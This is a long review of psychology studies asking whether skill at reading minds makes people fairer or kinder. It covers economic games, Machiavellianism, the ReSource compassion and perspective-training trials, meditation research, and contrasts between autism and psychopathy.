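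Evidence about who refuses unfair offers is inconsistent. In Sally and Hill's study, autistic children refused 68% of offers of three points or fewer, compared with 89% for the other children, but they also refused more fair offers. The larger of the two Japanese studies found that children who understood false beliefs refused less often, while the smaller one and Schug and colleagues found no link. Mentalizing could make refusals more or less likely. A child who recognizes greed may be angrier about it, as adults apparently are. In one experiment that Sally and Hill cite, the least that adults would accept out of $10 averaged $2.91 when a person chose the split and $1.20 when a roulette wheel did.

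### Knowing what is fair and holding back

Max Planck Society's *Poor impulse control keeps children from sharing* (2012) describes a study by Nikolaus Steinbeis, Boris Bernhardt and Tania Singer. In the study, 174 children aged 6 to 13 divided poker chips, exchangeable for gifts, between themselves and an anonymous partner. Most older children offered more when the partner could refuse, while younger children offered about the same either way.

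The younger children understood fairness, and the researchers also ruled out intelligence, willingness to take risks and social competence as explanations. Children with better impulse control were more strategic. In brain scans of 28 children, the more strategic ones had more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control behavior.

To be strategically fair, a child has to predict that the partner will refuse a small offer and then resist the temptation to make one. Most six-year-olds can pass the Sally task, so resisting may be the harder part at these ages. Prediction could matter more among preschoolers, many of whom still fail the task. Sally and Hill's results complicate this account, because their six-year-olds raised their first offers more than any other group when the partner gained the power to refuse. But they tested only 14 six-year-olds, so Steinbeis's team provides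 the better evidence about age.

### Do adults who read minds well make fairer offers?

*In Others' Shoes* (Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2014) tested 116 students at a German university. Each student played both roles in the ultimatum game and decided what to give in the dictator game. They had 90 units to divide in steps of 10, so nobody could offer exactly half. Students offered an average of 40% in the ultimatum game and 25% in the dictator game.

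Empathy did not predict offers in either game, whether students rated their general concern for others or how strongly they shared the emotions of people in photographs. Their ability to name those emotions didn't predict offers either. Students who rated themselves higher on perspective taking gave slightly more as dictators, but the link fell short of statistical significance, and they did not offer more in the ultimatum game. If mentalizing predicted only strategic fairness, its link with ultimatum offers should have been the stronger one.

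But a questionnaire is a poor test of skill. Artinger and colleagues also used a better test, paying students for accurately predicting what others in the experiment would offer and accept. Neither the perspective-taking questionnaire nor the emotion test predicted how accurate the students' predictions were.

Students whom the researchers called fair, because they gave more than average as dictators, were better than selfish students at predicting offers. They may not have had greater insight, since the most common offer in both games was 40 of the 90 units and a fair student could do well by assuming that others would behave as they did. The two groups were equally good at predicting which offers people would refuse, the information a selfish proposer most needs.

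Selfish students who predicted refusals more accurately also made more profitable offers. A selfish student who was one standard deviation more accurate could expect to earn about 6 more of the 90 units. Among fair students, accuracy made no significant difference to earnings, perhaps because most of them already made offers that were unlikely to be refused.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding real people who behave like Greg in the example. However, selfish students who didn't understand the experiment could have both predicted badly and made bad offers. The rules for rewarding predictions were hard to follow, since only 52% of students would have passed the three practice questions with only one attempt at each.

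Even adults who can predict a refusal don't always do so unless prompted. Sally and Hill cite an ultimatum game between a seller, who proposed the split, and a buyer. Sellers offered an average of $3.71 out of $10, but $4.17 when the instructions told them to consider what the buyer would choose and expect. Similar instructions made people take more in the chocolate-chip contest, where their rivals had no veto.

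### Machiavellian players under threat

Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, scanned the brains of about two dozen male students while they divided money with a partner. In some rounds the partner had to accept the split, and in others the partner could punish a mean giver by taking away some or all of his money. According to Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*, the students gave less than 10% on average when they couldn't be punished and close to half when they could. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism gave less than others when they couldn't be punished, were best at avoiding punishment, and earned the most.

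Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher, called the more Machiavellian students "socially intelligent, selfish people" in Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment* and said they were good at sensing when punishment was likely. But the experiment didn't require this skill, because the researchers told both players before each round whether punishment was possible. The students did have to judge how much would satisfy their partner, but it's easy to guess that half is safe. Spitzer's team found that the more Machiavellian students had more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps people assess threats. This suggests that they took the threat of punishment seriously, not that they understood their partners better.

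Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark Side of Personality*, found a similar pattern in 179 Zurich students. In their trust game, an investor could send money to a trustee, the researchers tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. In some rounds, the investor could then pay to punish the trustee, who lost five francs for every franc the investor spent. The researchers identified an antisocial profile that combined high Machiavellianism with low self-rated empathy, trustworthiness and agreeableness.

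Without punishment, students who fitted this profile invested less and returned less than others. When punishment was possible, they increased both, and they adjusted more strongly than students with any other personality profile. This makes the earlier result more credible, though Fehr worked on both studies. It also suggests that people can be highly strategic while describing themselves as unempathetic.

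*Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game* (Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei, 2018) describes a Hungarian study that used a version of the trust game without punishment. The researchers gave students 1,000 forints, about $4, and doubled whatever they invested. Machiavellianism was unrelated to how much students invested (*r* = −.005), but more Machiavellian students returned less when they were trustees (*r* = −.205) and ended with more money (*r* = .218). High scorers finished with about 6% more money than low scorers.

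The correlation with returns is uncertain. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.02 to −.37, and the abstract reports 80 participants while the methods section reports 116. But Szijjártó and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Gunnthorsdottir and others that found the same pattern of normal investment and lower returns.

Bereczkei, Deak and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlates of Machiavellian strategies in a social dilemma task*, find it puzzling that Machiavellian people do so well in such games despite being poor mind readers. This is mostly not a puzzle in the trust game, because a trustee can earn more by keeping more, without understanding anybody. Szijjártó's students didn't even have a real partner to understand, since they were unknowingly playing with the experimenter, and in a similar Hungarian study, which Business Insider India describes, the partner was a computer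 algorithm. The Machiavellian students also didn't simply maximize their profit, since they returned 427 forints on average in an anonymous game where returning nothing would have earned them the most.

People with stronger psychopathic traits also tend to cooperate less. *Take the Money and Run* cites research in which pairs of people with strong psychopathic traits were more likely to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma. It also cites a study in which students who scored higher on "Machiavellian egocentricity" cooperated less.

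### Does mentalizing predict only strategic fairness?

Some evidence from young children supports the claim that mentalizing predicts strategic but not genuine fairness. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* reports that children with better mentalizing share more equally in ultimatum games, while dictator games show no link or only a partial one. In Cowell's dictator game with stickers, children who passed the Sally task gave less. *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?* reports that children who failed a false-belief test made smaller first offers in the ultimatum game.

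Most of this evidence compares different children in different studies, though. Finding a significant link in one game but not in another doesn't establish that the two links differ, especially when the samples are small. To test that, researchers would need to give several hundred children both games and compare the correlations directly.

Other evidence counts against the claim. Schug and colleagues found that preschoolers with better mentalizing were more generous in a dictator game when their partner had just made them a fair offer. The partner could no longer refuse anything, so fear of refusal can't explain the generosity. The children may have been repaying a kindness or trying to please the partner. Outside games, children with better mentalizing are also slightly more helpful, often when nobody would punish them for doing nothing.

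In *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, Gianotti, Nash and colleagues distinguish people who are reliably fair from those who are fair only to avoid sanctions and those who are reliably unfair. The reliably fair people had more resting activity in the right temporo-parietal junction. Many researchers associate this region with mentalizing, so the result might mean that genuinely fair people think more about other minds. But the region is also involved in attention, and resting activity doesn't measure how well someone mentalizes.

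In adults, there is little evidence that skill at reading minds explains strategic fairness. Scores on Artinger's mentalizing tests didn't predict ultimatum offers, and the Machiavellian students in Spitzer's study adjusted to a threat that the researchers had announced, so they didn't have to infer it. Nearly every adult can work out that a stranger might refuse an insulting offer, so differences in strategic fairness probably depend more on how selfish people are than on how well they read minds.

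People can also make fair offers by following a rule. Four of the 11 proposers who failed the Sally task in Takagishi's first study still offered at least half. Sally and Hill discuss a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, where average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia. Offers were higher where people depended more on cooperation and market exchange, which suggests that players applied local customs to an unfamiliar game. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* notes that ultimatum studies of children don't usually distinguish disliking unequal outcomes from obeying a norm.

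### Games and everyday conduct

How a person splits ten candies or four dollars with a stranger may tell us little about their character. Sally and Hill raise a version of this concern. The autistic and non-autistic children behaved much more alike in the games than they would in conversation, pretend play or friendship, so the games evidently left out much of what makes social life difficult. Artinger and colleagues warn that their null result for empathy may not extend to less abstract settings. Empathy may have little effect on what people give an anonymous student who is no worse off than they are, but a larger effect on whether they help someone in trouble.

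Anonymity is useful in these games because it removes the rewards that normally make selfish people behave well. If Greg buys Tom lunch, he may like Tom or may want a favor next week, and an observer can't easily tell which. In the dictator game, the recipient can't return the favor. Researchers can therefore use the games to show that some fairness depends on punishment, even if the games poorly predict how often a particular person will be fair at work.

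They may also make mentalizing look less useful to selfish people than it is. If Greg is thinking of taking credit for Tom's report, nobody will tell him whether Tom can punish him. He has to guess whether Tom will notice and mind, and whether their manager will believe Tom. Researchers could test this by having the same players meet repeatedly and work out from each partner's behavior who would retaliate. If skill helps selfish people there, the good mind readers among them should cheat the forgiving partners and treat the vengeful ones fairly.

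## Training adults in perspective-taking and in compassion

The game experiments didn't try to improve players' understanding of other people, so they can't show whether doing so would change how people behave. The best test of this in adults is the ReSource Project, which Tania Singer's group ran in Leipzig and Berlin between 2013 and 2016. Many of its volunteers spent three months learning to care more about other people and another three learning to understand them better. The researchers tested their compassion, mentalizing and generosity after each course.

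### Three courses, three months each

Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) report in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial* that the project had 332 healthy participants aged 20 to 55. Each course, or module, lasted about three months. It began with a three-day retreat, after which participants had a two-hour class every week and practiced daily at home.

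The attention module taught people to concentrate on their breathing and bodily sensations. According to *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices on Self-Reports*, the project told teachers not to allude to compassion in this module.

In the compassion module, participants silently repeated phrases such as "May you be happy" while thinking of someone they loved, then of themselves, then of people they felt neutral about, and eventually of people they found difficult. They also did a daily exercise with a partner, usually online. One person described a difficult moment from the past day and something they were grateful for, while the other listened without commenting, and then they swapped.

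In the perspective module, participants practiced observing their own thoughts as passing events. They also learned to identify "inner parts" of their personality, such as a Manager who likes to organize everything. In the partner exercise, the speaker retold something from the past day from the point of view of one of these parts, and the listener tried to guess which part was speaking. Speaking as her inner Manager, Ruth might complain that nobody at the budget meeting kept to the agenda, and her partner would have to identify the Manager from that complaint.

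| Group | People | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine-month group | 80 | Attention | Compassion | Perspective |
| Second nine-month group | 81 | Attention | Perspective | Compassion |
| Three-month group | 81 | Compassion | – | – |
| Untrained group | 90 | Tests only | Tests only | Tests only |

Most meditation programs mix several of these practices, so if people become kinder, it is unclear which one was responsible. In this study, the same people took the compassion and perspective modules separately, in different orders. Both modules involved a partner and about the same amount of practice, so neither factor can easily explain a difference between them. However, the study was not a simple randomized trial, because the researchers matched the groups on age, income, IQ and personality, and recruited the three-month group and 60 of the untrained participants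 about a year after everyone else.

### Did the training raise skill and care?

Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020), in *Differential benefits of mental training types*, tested whether each module improved what it was designed to train. Participants watched 15-second videos of people talking about their lives, some of whom had suffered badly. After each video, they rated how much compassion they felt and answered a multiple-choice question, either about what the speaker thought or intended or about the facts of the story. A separate task with arrows measured attention.

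Attention training reduced errors on the arrow task by 0.44 standard deviations compared with no training. Compassion training reduced them almost as much (0.40) in the group that began with it, although those participants also responded more slowly. Neither type of training significantly improved a combined score for speed and accuracy.

The next table shows how much more compassion ratings rose in each module than in the untrained group, in standard deviations.

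| Module | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.13 | 0.68 (significant) | 0.22 |
| Perspective | – | 0.36 (significant) | 0.15 |

Compassion training raised compassion ratings more than perspective training did, but the overall difference was only just significant and came mainly from the neutral videos. For videos of people who had suffered, both modules raised the ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, with no significant difference between them. This gives some support to the view that learning to understand people makes us care about them, at least by our own account.

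The evidence that the perspective module improved mentalizing is weaker. Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations in one group and 0.23 in the other. The improvement was significantly larger than after compassion training, but not significantly larger than in the untrained group. The result for accuracy alone was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Answers to the factual questions did not improve, so participants had not simply become better at multiple-choice tests. Trautwein and colleagues also cite an analysis in which people who had identified more inner parts gained more in mentalizing. The improvement is better described as small and uncertain, although Singer presents it as an established result.

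### What happened to conduct

Böckler and colleagues combined their measures of prosocial behavior into three scores. The first, for altruistic behavior, covered giving and trusting in money games, donating to real charities, helping another player through a maze, and hypothetical choices about sharing. The second, for what they call norm-motivated behavior, covered paying to punish unfair players. The third combined questionnaires on helpfulness, empathy and Machiavellianism. The figures below are differences from the untrained group, in standard deviations.

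| Module | Altruistic behavior | Punishing unfairness | Self-rated prosociality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Not significant | No effect | 0.27 |
| Compassion | 0.30 | No effect | 0.40 |
| Perspective | Not significant | No effect | 0.36 |

Altruistic behavior rose significantly only after compassion training. The effect size was 0.30, meaning that the average person who took the training improved more than about 62% of untrained people. Participants in every group, trained or not, punished unfair players less over time, probably because they got used to the games.

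Participants rated themselves as more prosocial after all three modules, but the rise in their self-ratings was unrelated to any change in their generosity (*r* = −.02). From questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that paying attention to one's breathing makes people kinder.

The results for compassion training are less consistent than the average suggests. The first nine-month group showed no significant change in altruistic behavior over the whole program, although its compassion ratings rose more than any other group's. However, the compassion module's effect on altruistic behavior did not differ significantly between the three groups that took it.

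### Why didn't perspective training make people more generous?

Altruistic behavior did not change significantly after the perspective module, as we would expect if skill at reading minds is a neutral tool. But the module may have improved that skill too little to produce a detectable change in behavior.

Böckler and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to doubt that a course in perspective-taking makes people much more or less generous, but it can't rule out a small effect. Suppose the perspective training raised mentalizing by 0.27 standard deviations, the average of the two groups' gains. If the correlation of .19 between mentalizing and helping in children also holds for adults, and arises entirely because mentalizing causes helping, altruistic behavior would rise by about 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting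 that, and the experiment had roughly 150 with perspective training and 85 without. The main analysis also compared each module with no training rather than with the other modules, so it doesn't establish that compassion training increased altruism more than perspective training did.

The altruism tasks also required very little mind reading, since someone can give €20 to a charity without working out what anybody thinks. Ruth, who is kind but obtuse and urges a frightened Tom to take leave, would do well on these tasks. If the perspective module had taught her to recognize his fear, she would have become much more useful to him, but her scores on these tasks would not have risen.

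Selfish uses of the skill were even harder to detect, because none of the three scores measured whether people lied, flattered or took advantage of someone's fears. Böckler and colleagues did measure strategic fairness, where selfish people could be expected to use better predictions of others, but they left it out of the scores because they weren't sure it belonged to a distinct kind of prosocial behavior. The three-year-olds who learned about false beliefs began to lie partly because a game rewarded them for it, but nothing in the ReSource altruism tasks rewarded deception.

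### Volunteers, module order and expectations

The ReSource project accepted only healthy adults, and people who sign up for months of meditation may be unusually willing to work on themselves. They also trained in a benevolent setting. In the perspective module, they practiced with partners who trusted them with stories about their day, and they tried to see things from the point of view of people they found difficult. A sales course could teach the same skill to close deals. We therefore can't infer from ReSource what would happen if Greg, who lies to get out of work, became better at reading his colleagues.

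However, the neutral-tool hypothesis predicts that kind volunteers will become more helpful as their skill improves. The lack of a clear rise in altruism therefore counts slightly against that hypothesis too, unless the gain in skill was too small or the tasks gave no opportunity to use it, both of which seem likely.

The order of the modules matters less for the altruism result than for the compassion ratings. Compassion training raised the ratings most when it came straight after attention training, perhaps because people first need to learn to concentrate. Everyone who took the perspective module had already had attention training, and half had also had compassion training. Trautwein and colleagues lacked the money and time for a group that took only the perspective module, so its effect on people with no earlier training is unknown.

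Participants' expectations are a more serious worry. After three months of wishing strangers well, they could easily guess why they were being asked to donate. Böckler and colleagues made the tests anonymous and largely computerized, and kept the teachers separate from the people who collected and analyzed the data. They argue that comparing trained people with untrained ones also controls for the wish to please the researchers, but untrained people had no reason to show that training had worked. The other two modules provide a better check. If participants had wanted to look like good students of meditation, their altruism scores should have risen after every module, as their self-ratings did. They did not, so a general wish to please is an unlikely explanation, though people may still have expected compassion training in particular to make them generous.

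*Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) controlled for this kind of expectation by comparing a four-week compassion course with a placebo that participants were told was oxytocin, a hormone that supposedly increases compassion. But the study had only 57 people in three groups, far too few to detect an effect on behavior as small as the one in ReSource.

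It is also unclear how well the altruism scores reflect everyday behavior. The stakes were small, some of the choices were hypothetical, and the anonymous players were really computer scripts. Böckler and colleagues retested some participants 4.5 or 10 months after the program but left those results out of their paper, so the paper doesn't show whether the generosity lasted.

### Shorter compassion courses

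In other experiments, much shorter compassion training increased generosity. In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (2013), Weng, Fox and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to audio training in either compassion or reappraisal, for half an hour a day over two weeks. The compassion group practiced compassion for a loved one, themselves, a stranger and a difficult person. The reappraisal group practiced reinterpreting stressful events so that they felt less upsetting.

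Afterwards, each participant saw a player with $10 give only $1 to someone who had nothing. Participants could spend any part of their own $5 to make that player give the recipient twice what they spent. Those who had practiced compassion spent $1.14 on average, and those who had practiced reappraisal spent $0.62, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations.

This is more than twice the effect in ReSource after less than a sixth of the time, which is a reason for caution. Weng and colleagues analyzed only 41 people, after excluding 15 who suspected that the other players weren't real, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3 standard deviations. They also didn't measure generosity before the training. Reappraisal training might have made people less generous by teaching them to feel better about upsetting things, although the compassion group also spent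 more than a separate untrained sample.

Spending money in this game helps the victim but also hurts the unfair player, so some participants may have wanted to punish him. But among 72 untrained people, those who rated themselves higher on empathic concern spent more (*r* = .43), so the game probably does measure concern to some extent. *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) avoided the problem with the maze game that ReSource later used, in which helping another player punishes nobody. People helped more after short compassion training but not after memory training.

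### How reliable is meditation research?

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomized trials with 1,685 healthy adults and combined the results of 16. The average effect across all kinds of meditation was *r* = .26 on prosocial feelings and behavior. Meditation increased compassion (.37) and empathy (.44), but had no significant effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection to others. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61% of the studies as weak and none as strong.

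They were especially concerned about who taught the courses. Compassion rose significantly when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study (.42), but not when somebody else taught or participants followed written or recorded instructions (.26). An author may be a more inspiring teacher, or may unintentionally encourage participants to give the answers the author hopes for. They also report that compassion rose significantly compared with people on a waiting list, but not compared with people who did some other activity.

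Both concerns are reasonable, but the figures only weakly support them. The average effect on compassion was .36 compared with waiting lists and .37 compared with other activities. The second effect wasn't statistically significant because its confidence interval was much wider (−.04 to .78). The difference between courses taught by a study's author and other courses wasn't statistically significant either.

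A bigger problem for our question is that many of the compassion studies used a questionnaire on self-compassion. People could become much gentler with themselves without treating others any better.

The search for studies ended in May 2015, so the review includes neither ReSource nor later trials. Bousselmi et al. cite two meta-analyses, from 2020 and 2022, as largely supporting the idea that meditation makes people more prosocial.

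### Trials since 2024

The most relevant recent trial compared compassion training with relaxation classes of the same intensity. Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, assigned 34 classes (876 students) in four Chinese secondary schools to eight weeks of one or the other. A year later, scores for prosocial moral development had risen 0.28 standard deviations more in the compassion classes, after a larger gain during the course. That is close to the effect on altruistic behavior in ReSource, and the comparison with relaxation classes makes it less likely that the gain came from simply doing something calming. But Sun's participants were teenagers, and a higher score for moral development doesn't necessarily mean giving away more money.

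Attention training alone can have the opposite effect. In *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* (2024), participants made fewer choices that benefited other people or the environment after mindfulness training, although the researchers had predicted they would make more. Together with the ReSource results, this suggests that meditation doesn't make people generous unless it teaches them to care about others.

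*Meditation training and non-native language training both reduce older adults loneliness* (2025) describes an 18-month trial in which older adults who learned to meditate became less lonely, but so did those who took language lessons. The benefit may come from any regular class, but researchers would have attributed it to meditation if they had compared the meditators only with people on a waiting list.

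Singer's group has since concentrated on the partner exercise from the compassion module. Max Planck Society's *Social online training helps against loneliness and depression* (2024) reports that ten weeks of the exercise online significantly reduced loneliness, while mindfulness meditation done alone did not. The project had no perspective-taking course, so it was not a test of the ReSource finding most relevant here, that months of practice at understanding other people did not clearly make adults more generous. A better test would use a course that improves mentalizing more, and would give participants chances to help someone whose needs aren't obvious and to profit by deceiving that person.

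## The view that skill amplifies whatever motive is present

According to the neutral-tool hypothesis, skill at reading minds amplifies whatever motive a person already has. The motive determines what the person tries to do, and the skill determines how well they do it. If a course made both Ruth and Greg better at reading Tom, Ruth would probably find better ways to reassure him, and Greg would find better ways to get Tom to cover for him.

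Researchers can test this account with a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several measures at once:

kind conduct = *a* + *b* × skill + *c* × motive + *d* × skill × motive

Motive is positive for people who wish others well, negative for people who want to exploit them, and zero for people who are indifferent. The main effect of skill, *b*, is therefore its effect on indifferent people. If this view is right, *b* should be zero and the interaction, *d*, should be positive. For example, if *b* is 0 and *d* is 0.3, one more point of skill raises kind conduct by 0.3 for Ruth, whose motive is +1, and lowers it by 0.3 for Greg, whose motive is −1.

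Questionnaires about motives have no natural zero, so researchers usually set zero at the sample average. If the average person is fairly kind, *b* will be positive even if the account is right. A small positive main effect is therefore consistent with the account, but the lack of any interaction would refute it.

### How a weak average can hide strong links

Suppose skill correlates +.3 with kind conduct among the 80% of people who are well disposed, and −.3 among the other 20%. If the two groups have the same average scores and the same spread, the correlation for everyone together is .8 × .3 + .2 × (−.3) = .18. If the well-disposed group were instead one standard deviation kinder on average, the correlation would fall only slightly, to about .17.

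That is close to the observed correlation of .19 between mentalizing and helping in children, but the match isn't evidence for the account, because an equally weak link in every child would produce the same correlation.

The same example fits the bullying data poorly. If skill made 80% of children bully less and 20% bully more, to the same degree, the overall correlation should be about −.18, but it is close to zero. Perhaps well-disposed children rarely bully even when they read minds badly, so skill has little to reduce. This is plausible, but defenders of the account have to make such assumptions before seeing the data, because otherwise the account could fit any average correlation.

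### Direct tests

Stéphane Côté and four colleagues tested this view in adults in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011). The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes their two studies. In the first, participants rated how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self, which psychologists call moral identity. They then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more improved a person's chance of winning a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People with a stronger moral identity took fewer points, especially if they knew a lot about managing emotions.

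In the second study, university employees completed a survey of Machiavellianism and a test of how to manage emotions, according to Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014). The more Machiavellian employees were, the worse they reported treating coworkers, for example by embarrassing them in public. This link was also stronger among those who scored well on the test.

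The account predicts both interactions. However, someone can know how to calm a nervous colleague without being able to notice that he is nervous, so the test didn't measure mentalizing itself. The second study also relied on employees' reports of their own Machiavellianism and misconduct. People who understand emotions may describe themselves more accurately, which would strengthen the correlation between the two reports even if skill made nobody behave worse. The first study is more convincing on this point because it measured what people did.

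Renouf (2009), in *La théorie de l'esprit à la petite enfance*, tested 399 French-Canadian children. At five, they answered questions about a misleading object, such as a sponge painted to look like a rock. A year later, their kindergarten teachers rated how often the children did kind things, such as comforting a crying child, and how often they hurt others indirectly, for example by turning classmates against someone.

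Researchers at an American psychiatric hospital looked for a similar pattern among ringleaders. They gave 100 patients aged 10 to 15 a set of stories like Happé's. Psychiatrists rated the patients' narcissism, and teachers who spent the whole school day with the patients rated how often they led bullying. The table shows the change in each kind of aggression, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation increase in mentalizing skill.

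| Outcome | Trait that might change the link | Low on the trait | Average | High on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect aggression (Renouf) | Prosocial behavior | .27 | .15 | .04 (not significant) |
| Ringleader bullying (hospital patients) | Narcissism | −.61 | −.04 (not significant) | .50 |

The hospital results on narcissism fit the account closely. Skill had no overall link with bullying, but skilled patients bullied more if they were narcissistic and less if they were not. However, both of these links only just reached significance, and each appears to come from only 19 patients. Callousness did not change the link between skill and bullying, which is a problem for the account because callousness is a more direct measure of not caring about people than narcissism is.

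Renouf's results fit this view less well. Skill was associated with more indirect aggression among unkind and average children, and there was no sign that it made kind children gentler. If the trend were linear, skill would be associated with less aggression only in children more than about 1.4 standard deviations kinder than average. Most of the children were rarely aggressive, so skill may have had little aggression to reduce. But Renouf found a link only with indirect aggression, whereas O'Toole (2017), in *Executive Function and Theory of Mind*, found that mentalizing and self-control together predicted young children's physical aggression but not relational aggression.

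In a second study, of 574 twins, Renouf examined whether being bullied changes how children use the skill. Among children whom classmates often picked on, worse mind readers lashed out more when provoked, while better ones used more planned aggression to get what they wanted. Renouf suggests that the skilled victims were trying to regain power and status. *Interactive Links Between Theory of Mind, Peer Victimization, and Reactive and Proactive* (2010), the published version, says the results challenge the view that aggressive children lack social skills. But the results only partly support amplification, because being bullied is a circumstance, even if it can give a child a motive, and the children who lashed out are more like Dan, who misreads an accident as an attack. Renouf also hadn't expected victimization to affect planned aggression, and the link was clear only among twins with a sibling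 of the other sex.

Another study, of 211 pupils aged about ten, tested whether affective empathy changes the link between mentalizing and ringleader bullying. Its researchers highlight a different interaction. Better mind readers defended victims more, and among boys this link was stronger for those whom classmates liked. Being liked probably made it safer for these boys to act, so this is evidence about opportunity more than motive.

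Lonigro and colleagues compared children who, according to their teachers, used mentalizing in "nice" ways with children who used it in "nasty" ways. The nasty group understood thoughts and beliefs well, but the nice group showed more moral and emotional sensitivity. The nasty group's skill is unsurprising, since the researchers defined both groups by behavior that requires mentalizing. The difference in sensitivity is more informative, and it is what we would expect if skill amplifies whatever motive is present.

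### Why interactions are hard to establish

Detecting an interaction usually takes many more people than detecting a simple correlation. In the hypothetical example, researchers would need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between +.3 and −.3. If the true correlations were a more realistic .25 among well-disposed people and .05 among the rest, they would need nearly 1,200. All of these studies of children had fewer than half that many participants.

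Measurement error makes the problem worse, because errors in both scales affect their product. In Renouf's study of twins, the mentalizing test had a reliability of .77 and the ratings of victimization .60. The two measures were uncorrelated, so their product had a reliability of only about .46.

Interactions also replicate poorly. In the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, which repeated 100 psychology studies, they held up about half as often as simpler effects. The amplification studies also don't count as replications of each other, because they use different traits for motive, including moral identity, Machiavellianism, narcissism and ordinary helpfulness. Together they make the account more credible, but any one of the interactions could be a fluke.

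### Autistic people and people with psychopathic traits

Skill at reading minds can serve different motives only if the skill and caring about others can occur separately. Psychologists often illustrate this by contrasting autism with psychopathy. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies, 21 who were autistic, 23 with conduct problems but without callous traits, and 31 in a comparison group.

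The boys imagined hurting someone to get something they wanted. Those with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. The autistic boys answered much like the comparison group. The questions stated what the victim felt, so the boys didn't have to work it out. An autistic boy who doesn't notice that he has upset a friend may still care once he knows.

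The evidence that the callous boys read minds normally is weaker. All four groups averaged at least 13.2 out of 14 on the false-belief stories, so that test could barely separate them. In a harder task, the boys described cartoons in which triangles trick or persuade each other. The comparison boys averaged 13.8 out of 20, the callous boys 12.3 and the autistic boys 11.2. Jones and colleagues treat the callous boys' skill as intact because their scores did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. But the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, and the callous boys' average was closer to the autistic boys'. The callous boys also had lower IQs, which may explain part of the gap.

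Wang, Auyeung and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy, Theory of Mind, and Prosocial Behaviors in Autistic Children*, compared 96 autistic children in Guangzhou with 167 non-autistic children. All three mentalizing tasks were passed by 25% of the autistic children and 88% of the others. Parents rated the autistic children's empathy at 10.8 on average, compared with 19.4 for the others. This difference was significant until the researchers adjusted for IQ, autistic symptoms and other factors, and they report no difference in empathy. But adjusting for autistic symptoms removes much of what distinguishes the two groups, so the adjusted result is poor evidence that their empathy is the same.

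The differences among the autistic children are more useful. Parents who rated their children higher on affective empathy also rated them as more helpful, though this may be because the same person gave both ratings. Children who passed the mentalizing tasks gave an anonymous child about one more sticker than those who failed, after similar adjustments. Wang and colleagues included empathy and mentalizing in the same model but did not report whether mentalizing mattered more for the more empathetic children, which would have tested amplification directly.

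*Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* describes studies that found autistic people's emotional empathy to be lower than, equal to or higher than other people's. The findings differ partly because some researchers measured concern and others measured distress. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* notes that autistic people act morally, although researchers disagree about whether they lack empathy.

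*The relationship between psychopathy and autism* also reports that the contrast between the two conditions is clearer in adults than in children. In one study it reviews, children with more callous traits scored lower on both cognitive and affective empathy. In another, 22% of autistic adolescents scored above a cutoff for callous traits, compared with an expected rate of about 6% in the general population. Some of these adolescents may only show their feelings less, and the review calls for better ways to identify psychopathic traits in autistic people. Skill at reading minds and caring about others can therefore vary separately, but neither psychopathy nor autism is a pure case of having one without the other.

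### Does understanding itself make people care?

The rival view is that understanding someone gives us a reason to treat them well, whatever we wanted before. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that if I fully recognize that another person is as real as I am, I have a reason to relieve their pain, even if I feel no sympathy for them. Iris Murdoch gave the example of a woman who looks down on her son's wife as vulgar and childish. The woman makes herself look again, fairly and attentively, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and fresh. Murdoch treats the better understanding and the kinder attitude as a single change.

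The amplification account follows David Hume's view that beliefs move people to act only when combined with some desire or feeling. Nina knows that reading aloud shames Leo, and she uses this to hurt him. A follower of Murdoch could reply that Nina knows the fact without grasping what it is like for him. That may be true, but if understanding counts as real only when it makes people kinder, no bully or con artist could be a counterexample. To test the rival view, researchers have to measure understanding separately from kindness.

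Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, a related idea in psychology, holds that people who feel empathic concern for someone in need want that person's welfare for its own sake. In some of his experiments, participants could easily leave rather than watch someone suffer. Anyone who only wanted to end their own discomfort should have left, but people who felt strong concern tended to stay and help. Robert Cialdini and other critics replied that these people may be trying to relieve their own sadness, or may see the other person as part of themselves.

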